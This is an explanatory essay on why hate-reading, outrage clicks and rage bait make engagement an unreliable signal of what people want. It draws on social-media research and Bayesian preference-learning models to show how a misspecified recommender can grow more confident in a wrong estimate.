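# Outrage clicks and hate-reading as ambiguous signals for learning human preferences

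## Attention, wanting, liking and endorsement

Recommender systems are the algorithms that select, filter and personalize what people see on social media, news sites, streaming services and online shops. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that these systems often work without a typed query, so they have to estimate what a person wants. Much of the evidence is engagement, meaning observable actions such as clicking, lingering, liking, replying and sharing. But people also engage with things they disapprove of, and a system that learns from engagement may mistakenly count that attention as a sign that they want more.

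Suppose a woman opens a social media app most mornings, reads a column by a writer she despises to the end and posts an angry reply. The app soon puts him at the top of her feed, along with two columnists who write like him. An engineer looking at her record would see a click, four minutes of reading and a reply, and the same record would fit at least four explanations. She may enjoy the daily quarrel. She may be monitoring an opponent, as a campaigner would. She may be unable to stop, though the habit spoils her mornings. Or she may want him gone and be replying to drive him off. If she enjoys the quarrel, showing her more of the same is reasonable. If she is monitoring him, she needs to see him but not his imitators. In the other two cases, she would be better off seeing less of him or none.

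Readers like her exist. Clarke (2013), in *Reading those columnists whose views we hate lets us feel good*, judged from comments in the Irish Times that at least one of its columnists drew twice as many dissenters as admirers, and was struck by how many came back every week to disagree. This is an impression from a comment section, and commenters are a small and unusual part of a readership, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

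### Hate-reading, outrage clicks and rage bait

Hate-reading means repeatedly seeking out content one dislikes or disapproves of. Dictionary.com's entry for *hate-read* dates the word to 2010–15. The equivalent word for television, *hate-watch*, is slightly older. Merriam-Webster gives 2008 as its first known use, and the linguist Ben Zimmer (2016) mentions citations back to 2005 in a mailing-list post titled *hate-watch*. The word caught on in 2012. World Wide Words' *Hate-watching* reported in March 2013 that internet commentators credited it to an article by Emily Nussbaum in the New Yorker of 27 April 2012. The earlier citations show that Nussbaum didn't coin the word, though she may have popularised it. Hate-watching was a candidate for the American Dialect Society's most useful word of 2012, but lost to the endings "-pocalypse" and "-mageddon". In December 2013 Clarke thought "hate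 read" had been in use for about two years, but said the practice was far older, since liberal households had long taken the News of the World and seethed over its reactionary columns.

These sources disagree on whether people enjoy hate-watching. Merriam-Webster defines it as watching a show for the pleasure of laughing at or criticizing it. The American Dialect Society defines it as continuing to watch a show despite an aversion to it, and does not mention pleasure. Dictionary.com applies "hate-read" to material that a person "professes to dislike", which leaves open the possibility that the reader likes it more than she admits.

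An outrage click is any engagement motivated by anger or disapproval, including a hostile reply. It need not be a habit, so a single angry click on a stranger's headline counts. Writers in the early 2010s tended to call it a "hate-click". When the women's site Bustle launched in 2013, its founder's announcement annoyed so many people that The Daily Dot wondered whether he had stumbled on a foolproof way to get them to click through his pages. The literary site Full Stop similarly asked how many of the hits on a Slate article headed "Don't Support Your Local Bookstore" came from people who knew before they opened it that it would outrage them, which a hit counter can't measure.

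Rage bait is content made to provoke anger to gain engagement. Oxford University Press named the term its Word of the Year on 1 December 2025 and reported that its use had tripled in twelve months (*The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait*, 2025). The earliest example Oxford gives is a 2002 post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, about a driver's reaction when another driver flashes their lights to get past. The term later became slang for viral tweets. By October 2026 it had also appeared in German. *Scrollen bis zum Koller* (Prange, 2026) uses it untranslated and relays experts' warnings that rage bait is a dangerous business model rather than a passing trend.

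Whether something is rage bait depends on what its maker intended, while hate-reading and outrage clicks depend on the audience. A columnist who believes what he writes can therefore get thousands of outrage clicks without producing rage bait.

### Three things a click might mean

Wanting is being drawn to something at the moment of choice. Liking is enjoying it while having it. Endorsement is approving, on reflection, of getting more of it. In everyday speech, "she wants to read him" can cover all three. This ambiguity is harmless in conversation but becomes a problem when someone has to build a system around it.

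The distinction between wanting and liking comes from laboratory work on reward. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) judge liking by facial reactions. Human infants, apes and rats all lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. They judge wanting by what an animal approaches and consumes. An opioid injected into one spot in the rat's nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, doubled or tripled the liking reactions to sugar and also made the rats eat more. At nearly every other spot in the nucleus accumbens, the drug made them eat more without increasing liking. Suppressing dopamine reduces wanting but does not change liking. Berridge and colleagues call this kind of wanting incentive salience, a pull that cues can trigger, and distinguish it from deliberate desire for a goal. They add that wanting and liking usually go together.

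In people, the evidence that wanting and liking can separate is strongest for drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose or another for salt water. The users reported that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they were sampling the two equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Reading a newspaper column is very different from taking cocaine. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) argues that the same specification of a reward normally produces both the motivation to seek it and the feeling on getting it, and that cases of separation often involve artificial interference or illness. The laboratory work is a good reason to measure wanting and liking separately, but it does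 not show that the woman in the columnist example is an addict or that her wanting and liking have separated.

The idea of endorsement comes from philosophy. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order one. He was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act. A doctor who wishes to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't wish to take the drug, has the second-order desire without the volition. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants his craving not to move him to do so, while a willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for someone who acts on desires without caring which of them prevails.

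Endorsement is close to a second-order volition, which is a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action, but endorsement concerns what content one is shown. An unwilling hate-reader wishes she didn't act on her urge to click, while a willing one clicks just as often and is content to do so. A wanton, who has no second-order volitions, is hard to survey. A reader who has never considered whether she ought to read a columnist has no endorsement to report, and asking her about it may create the opinion that the survey was meant to record.

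It is also not obvious that people's reflective judgments about their desires should settle what they prefer. One example in lecture notes from MIT is someone who wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful, which raises the question of what makes such a desire special. Another is a second-order desire implanted by hypnosis. Course notes from Pomona College raise the question of why one should stop at the second order, and include an exercise in finding a case where a person would be freer acting on the desire she wishes she lacked. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles moved towards the question of which elements of the mind a person identifies with wholeheartedly. A reader who says she wants fewer angry columns may mean it, or may be describing how she would like others to see her. What she endorses therefore also has to be estimated, and the estimate can be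 wrong.

Hate-readers' own accounts show many of the possible combinations of wanting, liking and endorsement. Salon's *Hate-watching “Smash” is one of life’s great pleasures* (2013) describes hate-watching as joyful and free of guilt, so all three align. Vice's *Why Hate-Reading Is Beautiful* defends hate-reading as a form of company, because the writer feels warm and united with online friends when they groan at an article together. A feed that removed such articles in the name of user welfare would take away something these people value.

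Some people enjoy hate-reading but do not approve of it. Skurnick, in *Why We Hate-Search*, describes searching the internet for news of people one dislikes, a habit she calls "cloaked in shame". When her therapist said it sounded like torture, Skurnick agreed, and called it divine. The enjoyment can also be mixed. The Paris Review's *Hate Reading* (2014) describes rereading a few loathed books as often as beloved ones, and compares the satisfaction to worrying a sore tooth. Sometimes people feel little except the urge to return. A man who told Digiday about the people he hate-follows said, "there is an unfollow button, but I keep coming back for more", and wondered whether he had some kind of pathology.

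These are essays and interviews, mostly by people who describe a bad habit entertainingly. They show that the combinations occur, but not how often.

The woman who reads the columnist can also illustrate the remaining combinations. If she feels a strong pull to check on him, hates reading him and thinks it her duty, she wants and endorses the column without liking it. If she feels the duty but not the pull, she keeps putting the column off, and only endorsement is left. She might enjoy a long article on the city budget once she had started it, and she would approve of having read it, but she never opens it. A gossip clip that plays automatically may amuse her, although she would not have looked for it and does not care to see another. Only the first of these cases produces many clicks. Engagement is therefore fairly good evidence of wanting but much weaker evidence of liking or endorsement,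 and things people endorse without wanting hardly appear in the data.

### From signals to a ranked feed

An implicit signal is behaviour from which a system infers a preference, although the person did not mean to report one. Explicit feedback is a deliberate report to the system, such as a survey answer, a rating or a press on "see less often". The distinction depends on whom the person is addressing. The woman's reply to the columnist is explicit, and may even say "nobody should read this", but she addresses it to him, so it is an implicit signal to a ranking system that only counts replies.

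A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person by assuming that choices show what the person wants. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. The idea of revealed preference comes from economics, where the standard case is a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another. Clicks in a feed fit this case less well. The shopper gives up money, whereas a click takes a few seconds; as a speaker quoted in Dictionary.com's entry put it, "People will hate-read things, but they won't hate-pay things." The shopper also knows what else is on the shelf, while the feed determines which alternatives the reader sees.

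Engagement-based ranking turns these inferences into an order. For each user *u* and each candidate item *i*, the system predicts the probability of every action *a* that it tracks, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

**score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)**

The items with the highest scores go to the top. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probabilities. The company chooses the weights *w*, which set how much a like, a reply or a share counts.

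Suppose the system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. (The ranking code that X published in 2023, when it was still Twitter, also weighted replies far more than likes.) Suppose it also predicts a 1% chance that the woman will like the column and a 20% chance that she will reply to it. The column then scores 0.01 + 1.00 = 1.01. For a friend's holiday photograph, it predicts a 30% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The column ranks first with about twice the score, even though she is thirty times as likely to like the photograph.

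The reply term multiplies the total probability of a reply, friendly or hostile, by a single positive weight, so a hostile reply adds as much to the column's score as a friendly one. The formula would also allow a company to predict hostile replies separately and give them a weight of zero or less, and to do the same with presses on "see less often". But a negative weight on hostile replies would be right for only some of the people who write them. It would suit the woman if she wants the columnist gone, but would work against her if she is monitoring him or enjoys the fight. With the single positive weight, each angry reply she writes raises the system's estimate that she will reply the next day, which raises the column's score.

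## Why people engage with content they disapprove of

Research on social media points to six motives for engaging with content one disapproves of: confronting an opponent, expressing moral outrage, curiosity about threats, keeping watch on the other side, amusement, and bonding with others who disapprove. A person can have several of these motives at once, but they tend to lead to different actions, and they differ in whether they leave the person glad to see more of the content or wishing they had seen none.

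### Confronting an opponent

People usually prefer information that agrees with them, a tendency psychologists call congeniality bias. Yet many of the comments under political posts come from opponents. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz (2024) named the confrontation effect, in which people engage more with content that conflicts with their ideology than with content that fits it. They tested it in six studies, and *The confrontation effect revealed* (Dolan, 2024) describes each one.

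| Study | Platform and sample | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A–1C | Facebook ads shown to US liberals and conservatives | Posts for or against gun control, Obamacare and President Trump | More clicks and comments on posts that opposed the user's views, on all three topics |
| 2 | 1,001 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk | One tweet for vegetarianism and one against | More comments on the tweet that conflicted with the person's own diet |
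| 3 | 802 people on Prolific | Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, with a choice either to comment or to see more from the author | More willing to comment on tweets they disagreed with, but less willing to follow the author |
| 4 | Facebook ads shown to US liberals and conservatives | Gun control posts that gave information or called for action | Calls to action drew more engagement from opponents |
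| 5 | 803 people on Prolific | Tweets about vaccines or about smartphone brands | A confrontation effect for vaccines but not for smartphones |
| 6 | 400 people on Prolific | A tweet by Joe Biden or Donald Trump, with or without a chance to comment | Outrage at an opposing tweet fell among those who could comment, compared with those who could not |

According to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, more than 500,000 Americans saw the Facebook posts. Mochon told Dolan that in some situations users were four times more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. The typical effect was presumably smaller, since that figure describes the most striking cases.

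The Facebook results also have a weakness common to experiments that use advertising. Donati and Song (2026) warn in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* that ad systems learn from early engagement and may show two versions of an ad to different kinds of users. Some of the gap could therefore come from Facebook's choice of audience. The online experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided who saw which tweet, but their participants were answering a researcher's question rather than scrolling at home.

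Study 3 matters most for preference learning. Mochon and Schwartz found that disagreement made people more likely to comment when given the chance, but less likely to accept an offer of more from the same author. A system that learned from comments would therefore send these people more of what they had turned down. So someone who replies to confront an opponent would usually not endorse seeing more from that person. Refusing to follow is imperfect evidence of this, though, because many platforms make follows visible and some people may avoid following so as not to look like supporters.

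Mochon and Schwartz attribute the effect to outrage. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (October 23rd, 2024)* (OBHDP, 2024), describes outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust that "compels" people to fight back. Studies 4 and 5 fit this explanation, since both threat and importance strengthened the effect. In Study 6, fighting back brought some relief. But the study compared people who could comment with people who had to stay silent after seeing the same kind of tweet, so it doesn't show that anyone was better off for having seen the tweet.

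Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, found that people were more likely to respond to comments they disagreed with, especially when the rest of the discussion was friendly to their own views. Confrontations may therefore come more often from people in the majority than from lone dissenters.

### Expressing moral outrage

Someone who wants to express outrage at a column may post, quote or share it so that her followers can see what the columnist has done, without ever writing to him as she would if she wanted to confront him. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, count a tweet as moral outrage if its author is reacting to a perceived violation of personal morals, feels something like anger, disgust or contempt, and wants to blame, hold responsible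 or punish someone.

"How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks" argues that people partly learn to express outrage from their audience. The study used a classifier trained on 26,000 tweets to measure outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users, then checked whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the next. The effect was real but weak. A user who normally got five likes or shares per tweet and then got ten for an outraged one would be expected to express 2–3% more outrage the following day. The effect was smaller for users with a longer history on the platform, which fits the idea that they had already adjusted to their audience.

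Brady and colleagues also found that people expressed more outrage when their networks did, beyond what their own preferences explained. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less effect on how much outrage people expressed. The researchers supplemented the Twitter data with two experiments on a simulated version of the site, with 240 participants in total. If they are right, outraged posts result partly from earlier likes and local norms, and a learner that treats them as evidence of a fixed taste for outrage is measuring something the platform helped create.

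Outraged posts can also look angrier than their authors are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they posted, then asked observers to judge the same messages. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the users reported. The text of a reply therefore does not reliably show how strongly its author objects.

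The older claim that moral and emotional words help a message spread has been challenged. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, estimated that each such word was associated with about 20% more sharing, an effect known as moral contagion. Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that correlations in such noisy data could support the claim. They tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis, "XYZ contagion", which holds that messages spread further if they contain more of the letters X, Y and Z. They reported finding this effect in four of six datasets, according to a passage that Bownds (2022) reproduces on a blog.

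*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered replication, again found moral contagion, at about 15% per word, and a pooled estimate across studies was 13%. Preregistration makes it harder to get a result by trying many analyses, but the finding is still a correlation. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that the effect on Chinese social media depended on the topic and the kind of user, and sometimes reversed.

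It is hard to say in general whether outraged people would endorse seeing more of what outrages them. A campaigner who shares a story of police misconduct probably wants to hear of the next case, but someone who shares it because everyone she knows is doing so may be glad when the subject changes. Sharing also takes little effort. Neuroscience News' *Moral Outrage Goes Viral, But Doesn't Drive Action Online* summarises an analysis of more than a million posts linked to petitions, in which outrage made posts spread further without significantly increasing signatures.

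### Curiosity about threats

Bad news may be worth knowing because it helps people avoid harm. This motive should lead people to click, and the best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website that spread uplifting stories through social media. To choose a headline for each story, its editors wrote several, showed them to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, which compared 53,699 headlines and produced about 2.8 million clicks.

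In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

Robertson and colleagues then looked at four emotions separately. They had predicted that words for sadness, fear and anger would all raise clicks and that words for joy would lower them. For each standard deviation increase in a headline's share of such words:

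- Sadness raised the odds of a click by 0.7%.
- Joy lowered them by 0.9%.
- Fear lowered them by 0.7%, the opposite of the prediction.
- Anger had no detectable effect.

Robertson and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether angry words affect clicks on Upworthy. The estimated coefficient was zero, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.002, and they had decided before seeing the data to call an effect absent only if the whole interval fell between −0.001 and 0.001. But the interval does rule out a large effect. Its upper end is below the whole interval for sadness, which ran from 0.003 to 0.009, so if angry words do attract clicks, they attract fewer than sad ones. Moral words reduced clicks. In an exploratory analysis of 24 compound emotions, outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks, but with that many comparisons the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

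This is evidence against the common claim that anger drives clicks, at least when the claim is about wording. It is much weaker evidence about outrage clicks, because the trials measured the words in headlines, not readers' feelings. One tested headline said a man's remarks about cannabis were "Going To Make Both Sides Angry", but it may have angered nobody, and a calmly worded headline can infuriate half its readers. The evidence is also limited because the readers had chosen a site that marketed itself as positive.

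Robertson and colleagues suggest another reason their results differ from earlier work on sharing. Anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking, because clicks are private while shares reveal something about the sharer to other people. Negativity seems to increase shares as well as clicks, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) indicates.

The drop in clicks for frightening words is some evidence against the idea that people click because they are curious about threats, though such words may put some readers off even when the subject interests them. Perceived danger does seem to matter in other research. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes research in which outrage often came from real concern about threats that appeared to be going viral. A person with this motive would endorse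 some of her clicks. A parent who opens a story about contaminated water in her town will want the next update. She may also open a tenth story about a murder a thousand miles away and wish afterwards that she hadn't, but both clicks are recorded the same way.

### Keeping watch on the other side

Campaigners, journalists and ordinary partisans have reasons to read their opponents without wanting to encourage them, so they probably like or share little of this material. Most research on platforms can't detect such reading because public data show likes and shares but not what people read.

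Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, got round this by building an imitation social media site. They ran one study in the United Kingdom, with 2,678 respondents, and three in the United States, with 856, 586 and 352. Each participant had 120 seconds with a feed of political posts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, in random order. The site cut every post off after about 100 characters. Participants could click "Read more" to see the rest, and could like or share the post. Barrie and colleagues treated "Read more" as attention and the other two actions as engagement. (In the broader sense of engagement used here, all three count.)

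For each action they estimated how strongly it followed a person's politics:

**g = change in [log-odds of acting on a right-leaning post − log-odds of acting on a left-leaning post] when a person's ideology moves one standard deviation to the right**

A value of zero would mean that conservatives and liberals split their actions between the two kinds of post in the same way. The pooled estimate was about 0.07 for "Read more" (ranging from −0.06 to 0.20 across the four studies) and about 0.63 for both likes and shares. In the US sample recruited to match the population on age, sex and party, the values were 1.14 for likes and 1.28 for shares.

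Between someone one standard deviation to the right of average and someone one standard deviation to the left, the relative odds of opening a right-leaning post differ by a factor of only e^0.14, or about 1.15. For likes, the factor is e^1.26, or about 3.5.

A learner trained only on "Read more" clicks would therefore have trouble telling these two people apart. It would show both a mixed feed, which might suit them, but it could not identify which posts either of them agreed with. A learner trained only on likes would identify their politics quite well but underestimate how much they read from the other side. If it filled their feeds with posts they would probably like, it would remove articles they would have opened. Neither kind of data shows what they would endorse, since a conservative who opens a left-wing post could be informing herself or compulsively reading something that upsets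 her.

The experiment shows that people read opponents' posts without liking or sharing them, but it doesn't show why. They may be keeping watch on the other side, or they may be curious or amused. Those keeping watch would endorse seeing the posts, though often only within limits. The site also had no reply button, so nobody could disapprove publicly. On a real platform, names and pictures would make a post's politics more obvious, and Barrie and colleagues accept that people might then avoid opponents more than they did in the experiment.

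### Amusement and company

Some people engage with content they disapprove of because they find it funny, and others because objecting to it together helps them connect with friends. A Vice writer who felt warmly towards people who groaned at the same article had both motives. People with these motives would naturally leave laughing reactions, or quote and share the content among friends.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found signs of both anger and mockery in responses to 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing party, such as a politician's name or "left-wing", was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share or retweet. The increase was 14% for general negative words, and there was no significant difference for words about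 the account's own side. On Facebook, each opposing-party word was associated with roughly twice as many "angry" reactions. In posts by news outlets, it was also associated with 2.9 times as many laughing reactions for liberal outlets and 2.5 times as many for conservative ones, which Rathje and colleagues interpreted as mockery.

The posts in this study came from accounts on one political side and attacked the other. Rathje and colleagues could not see who reacted, but many were probably followers of those accounts. A Democrat who presses "angry" on a Democratic senator's post about Republicans is angry at the Republicans and most likely agrees with the post. *Facebook reactions in the context of politics and social issues*, a review of research on these buttons, includes a similar case from Belgium, where supporters of the far-right party Vlaams Belang reacted to its posts with angry emojis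 because they shared the party's anger. So an outrage click may express disapproval of a post or of whatever the post attacks, and only the first is a reason to show fewer posts like it.

*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* also found that people feel a stronger urge to punish when they think others condemn the same act. The paper suggests that condemnation by a small group could grow into an online shaming as people who come across it join in.

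Hostility to the other side doesn't always draw more engagement than solidarity with one's own, however. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, studied 62,118 Facebook posts by American partisan accounts in July 2024. Early in the month, hostility was associated with a larger increase in engagement than solidarity was. This reversed among conservatives after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on 13 July, when posts expressing solidarity got 53% more engagement than those without it, and hostile posts got 20% more than those without hostility. It reversed among liberals after Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July, when the increases were 91% for solidarity and 79% for hostility. Both studies are correlational and cover the United States in years of intense partisanship.

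People who engage for amusement or company are the most likely to endorse seeing more, as the cheerful hate-watchers in Salon did. Their engagement can still mislead a learner, because they may be enjoying their friends' company and might not enjoy the same bad article alone. Rathje and colleagues also point to surveys in which people say they do not want political leaders to express hostility to the other party, although posts expressing such hostility did best in their data.

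### What each action carries

Clicking is the weakest evidence of approval, since people open posts from both sides at similar rates. Time spent on a post isn't a reliable sign of approval either. Donati and Song showed people online a set of posts about racial justice, written for the campaign group Color of Change, with or without comments underneath. Comments increased the time people spent on the posts by up to 43%, whether they supported or opposed the post, but opposing comments also cut donations to the group by 7.2%.

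Comments and likes can suggest opposite preferences. Donati and Song ran racial justice posts as Facebook ads that reached about 135,000 people. In strongly Republican areas, 1.3% of the people reached wrote a comment, compared with 0.8% in strongly Democratic areas. One-click reactions were less common in the Republican areas, at 7.5% compared with about 10%. Supportive comments stayed near 0.3% of people reached everywhere, so more than three quarters of the comments from Republican areas were not supportive. Even there, over 90% of the reactions were likes, loves or "care" emojis. A system would therefore rate Republican areas as the keener audience for these posts if it counted comments, but Democratic areas if it counted reactions. These figures are averages for postal areas, and Facebook showed the ads to people it expected to engage, so they are better evidence about commenting than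 about conservatives.

Hostile replies also come disproportionately from a few people. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, found that the most active 1% of users were significantly more likely to post hateful comments than the next 9%. Replies can affect other people's engagement too. In a second Facebook campaign, Donati and Song showed about a million people the posts with supportive comments, opposing comments, a mixture or none. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, while supportive comments had little effect. So one person's objection can raise measured engagement among people who did not object themselves.

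Quoting a post, which means reposting it with a comment, carries more disapproval than replying does. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, used a classifier to find rage bait in Japanese posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023. Relative to the poster's follower count, rage bait received likes about as fast as other posts but received replies and quotes faster. About 52% of replies to rage bait were negative in tone, compared with 21% of replies to other posts. For quotes, the figures were 63% and 23%.

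So almost half the replies to rage bait were positive. A negative reply isn't always disagreement, because the person replying may share the post's anger. The comparison is also slightly circular, because Qi and colleagues defined rage bait partly by its likelihood of provoking anger. The contrast between likes and replies is less circular, since the definition didn't mention either. Two human judges also agreed on what counted as rage bait only 78.5% of the time.

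Disapproval seems to suppress liking more clearly than it suppresses other actions. In *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, people who felt angrier at a tweet rated themselves less likely to like it, but their anger had no clear relation to whether they said they would share it or comment on it. The result for sharing and commenting does not fit well with the confrontation effect, though people may not predict their own replies well.

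As a sign of approval, sharing falls somewhere between liking and quoting. On Barrie and colleagues' imitation site, users' shares matched their ideology as closely as their likes did, which suggests that a share without comment usually expresses agreement. But people also share things to condemn them, and a count of shares includes both kinds.

Following an account comes closest to a request for more, because it delivers more of that account's posts. The vaccine study found that people were unwilling to follow authors whose tweets they were ready to answer. But some people do follow accounts they dislike. The man who told Digiday about his hate-follows had chosen to follow those accounts and repeatedly chose not to unfollow them.

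## What a learner concludes when it reads engagement as preference

A platform records clicks, replies and follows, but not the motives behind them. A preference learner is a system that estimates what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on the estimate. To infer motives from the platform's records, it has to assume something about how people's values lead to their actions. If that assumption leaves out people who reply because they disapprove, each reply can make the learner more confident in a wrong estimate of what they want.

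### From actions to values

Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which scores how good outcomes are, and works out how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and works back to a reward function that would explain them.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a Bayesian version. The learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each thing the person might value. It also has a choice model, which gives the probability of each action for a person with given values. When the person acts, Bayes' rule combines the two:

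**P(values | action) = P(action | values) × P(values) / P(action)**

An action is evidence for a set of values only if people with those values take it more often than other people do. If a columnist's supporters and critics replied equally often, a reply would not be evidence of support. What the learner concludes from a reply therefore depends on its choice model, which specifies how likely people with different values are to reply.

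The usual one is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that it is widespread in psychology, economics and AI. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × reward). Written out in full, for an action *a* chosen from a set of options *C*:

**P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(c)), summing over every option c in C**

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the option with the highest reward.

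Dividing the probability of one option by that of another removes the sum:

**P(a) / P(b) = exp(β · [r(a) − r(b)])**

Suppose the woman who reads the columnist chooses each morning between his column and a friend's photographs, and opens the column on four mornings out of five. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in reward is ln 4, about 1.39. If β is 1, the column is worth 1.39 more to her than the photographs. If β is 0.1, it is worth 13.9 more. Her choices fit both values of β equally well, but whenever β is positive, the option that someone chooses more often gets the higher reward.

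The model's only other explanation is noise. Noise can account for the one morning in five when she opened the photographs, and it could account for a week in which she happened to prefer the column. It can't account for months of the same pattern, because a person choosing at random would open each about half the time. No combination of β and reward describes someone who keeps opening a column she would rather not read, because the reward is a single number that has to represent both what she wants and what she endorses.

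The model may still predict her behavior very well. It gives an 80% probability that she will open the column tomorrow, and she probably will. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that accurate predictions of clicks hide a recommender system's failure to identify preferences, which is what its designers hope it will do. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner had limited his snacking by buying only a few small bags of Doritos, and the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. It has predicted his eating correctly, and a longer record of his eating would improve the prediction, but that record would not show that he wanted the small bags.

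The problem may be worse online than in a kitchen. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, especially where those signals are plentiful. If so, the data contain more of the woman's angry reactions than of her considered judgments.

### How more data strengthens an error

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a columnist's readers endorse seeing his posts and reply to 2% of them, while the other half disapprove and reply to 6%. The higher reply rate among disapprovers is consistent with Mochon and Schwartz's vaccine study, where people were more willing to comment on tweets they disagreed with.

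A learner given these rates starts with even odds that a given reader is an endorser. One reply multiplies those odds by 2/6, to 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. If she replies to three posts in a row, the odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 4%.

Now suppose the designers assumed that people seldom reply to what they dislike, and set the disapprovers' rate at 0.2%. Each reply then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2/0.2, or 10. One reply raises the learner's estimated probability of endorsement to 91%, and three raise it to 99.9%.

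| What the learner records | Probability of endorsement with the correct rates | Probability if it assumes disapprovers reply to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A reply to one post | 25% | 91% |
| Replies to three posts out of three | About 4% | 99.9% |
| Replies to six posts out of 100 | About 6% | Over 99.99% |

The last row shows what a typical disapprover would do, and it also counts the 94 posts she ignored. The correct learner treats those posts as slight evidence of endorsement, while the second learner treats them as slight evidence against it. That evidence is far too weak to correct the second learner's conclusion.

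The second learner has a misspecified model, one that leaves out how people actually choose, so more data may not correct it. It assumes that endorsers reply 2% of the time and disapprovers 0.2%. The woman's true rate of 6% fits neither, but 2% is closer, so a long record pushes the learner towards calling her an endorser. An engineer who checked the fit would notice that she replies three times as often as the model predicts even for endorsers, but wouldn't learn from this what was wrong with the model. Raising the assumed rate to 6% for either group would fix the fit, but she would be classed as a disapprover if the engineer changed the disapprovers' rate and as an endorser if the engineer changed the endorsers' rate.

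Steinhardt and Evans found the same pattern in a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she does it on the last day. One learner assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it on the final day, the learner attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that the task didn't matter to her.

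Steinhardt and Evans also explain why ordinary testing may not catch such mistakes. Someone might spend 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but small errors elsewhere might bring its score below 99%. A company that picked models by accuracy would then choose the wrong one.

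### What reply rates cannot settle

The obvious remedy is to measure the disapprovers' reply rate instead of guessing it. Reply data alone don't allow this, because nobody has labelled the disapprovers. Suppose that readers reply to 3% of a columnist's posts on average. That figure is a mixture:

**3% = (share who disapprove × their reply rate) + (share who endorse × their reply rate)**

An average reply rate of 3% doesn't show how many readers approve of a writer's posts. Everyone might endorse the posts and reply to 3% of them. Half the readers might disapprove and reply to 6%, while the other half endorse the posts and never reply. Or a quarter might disapprove and reply to 6%, while the rest reply to 2%. Measuring each reader's reply rate separately would help a little, because it would show whether readers fall into one group or two, but it would not show which group approves. If half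 the readers reply to 6% of posts and half to none, the repliers could be the writer's fans or enemies.

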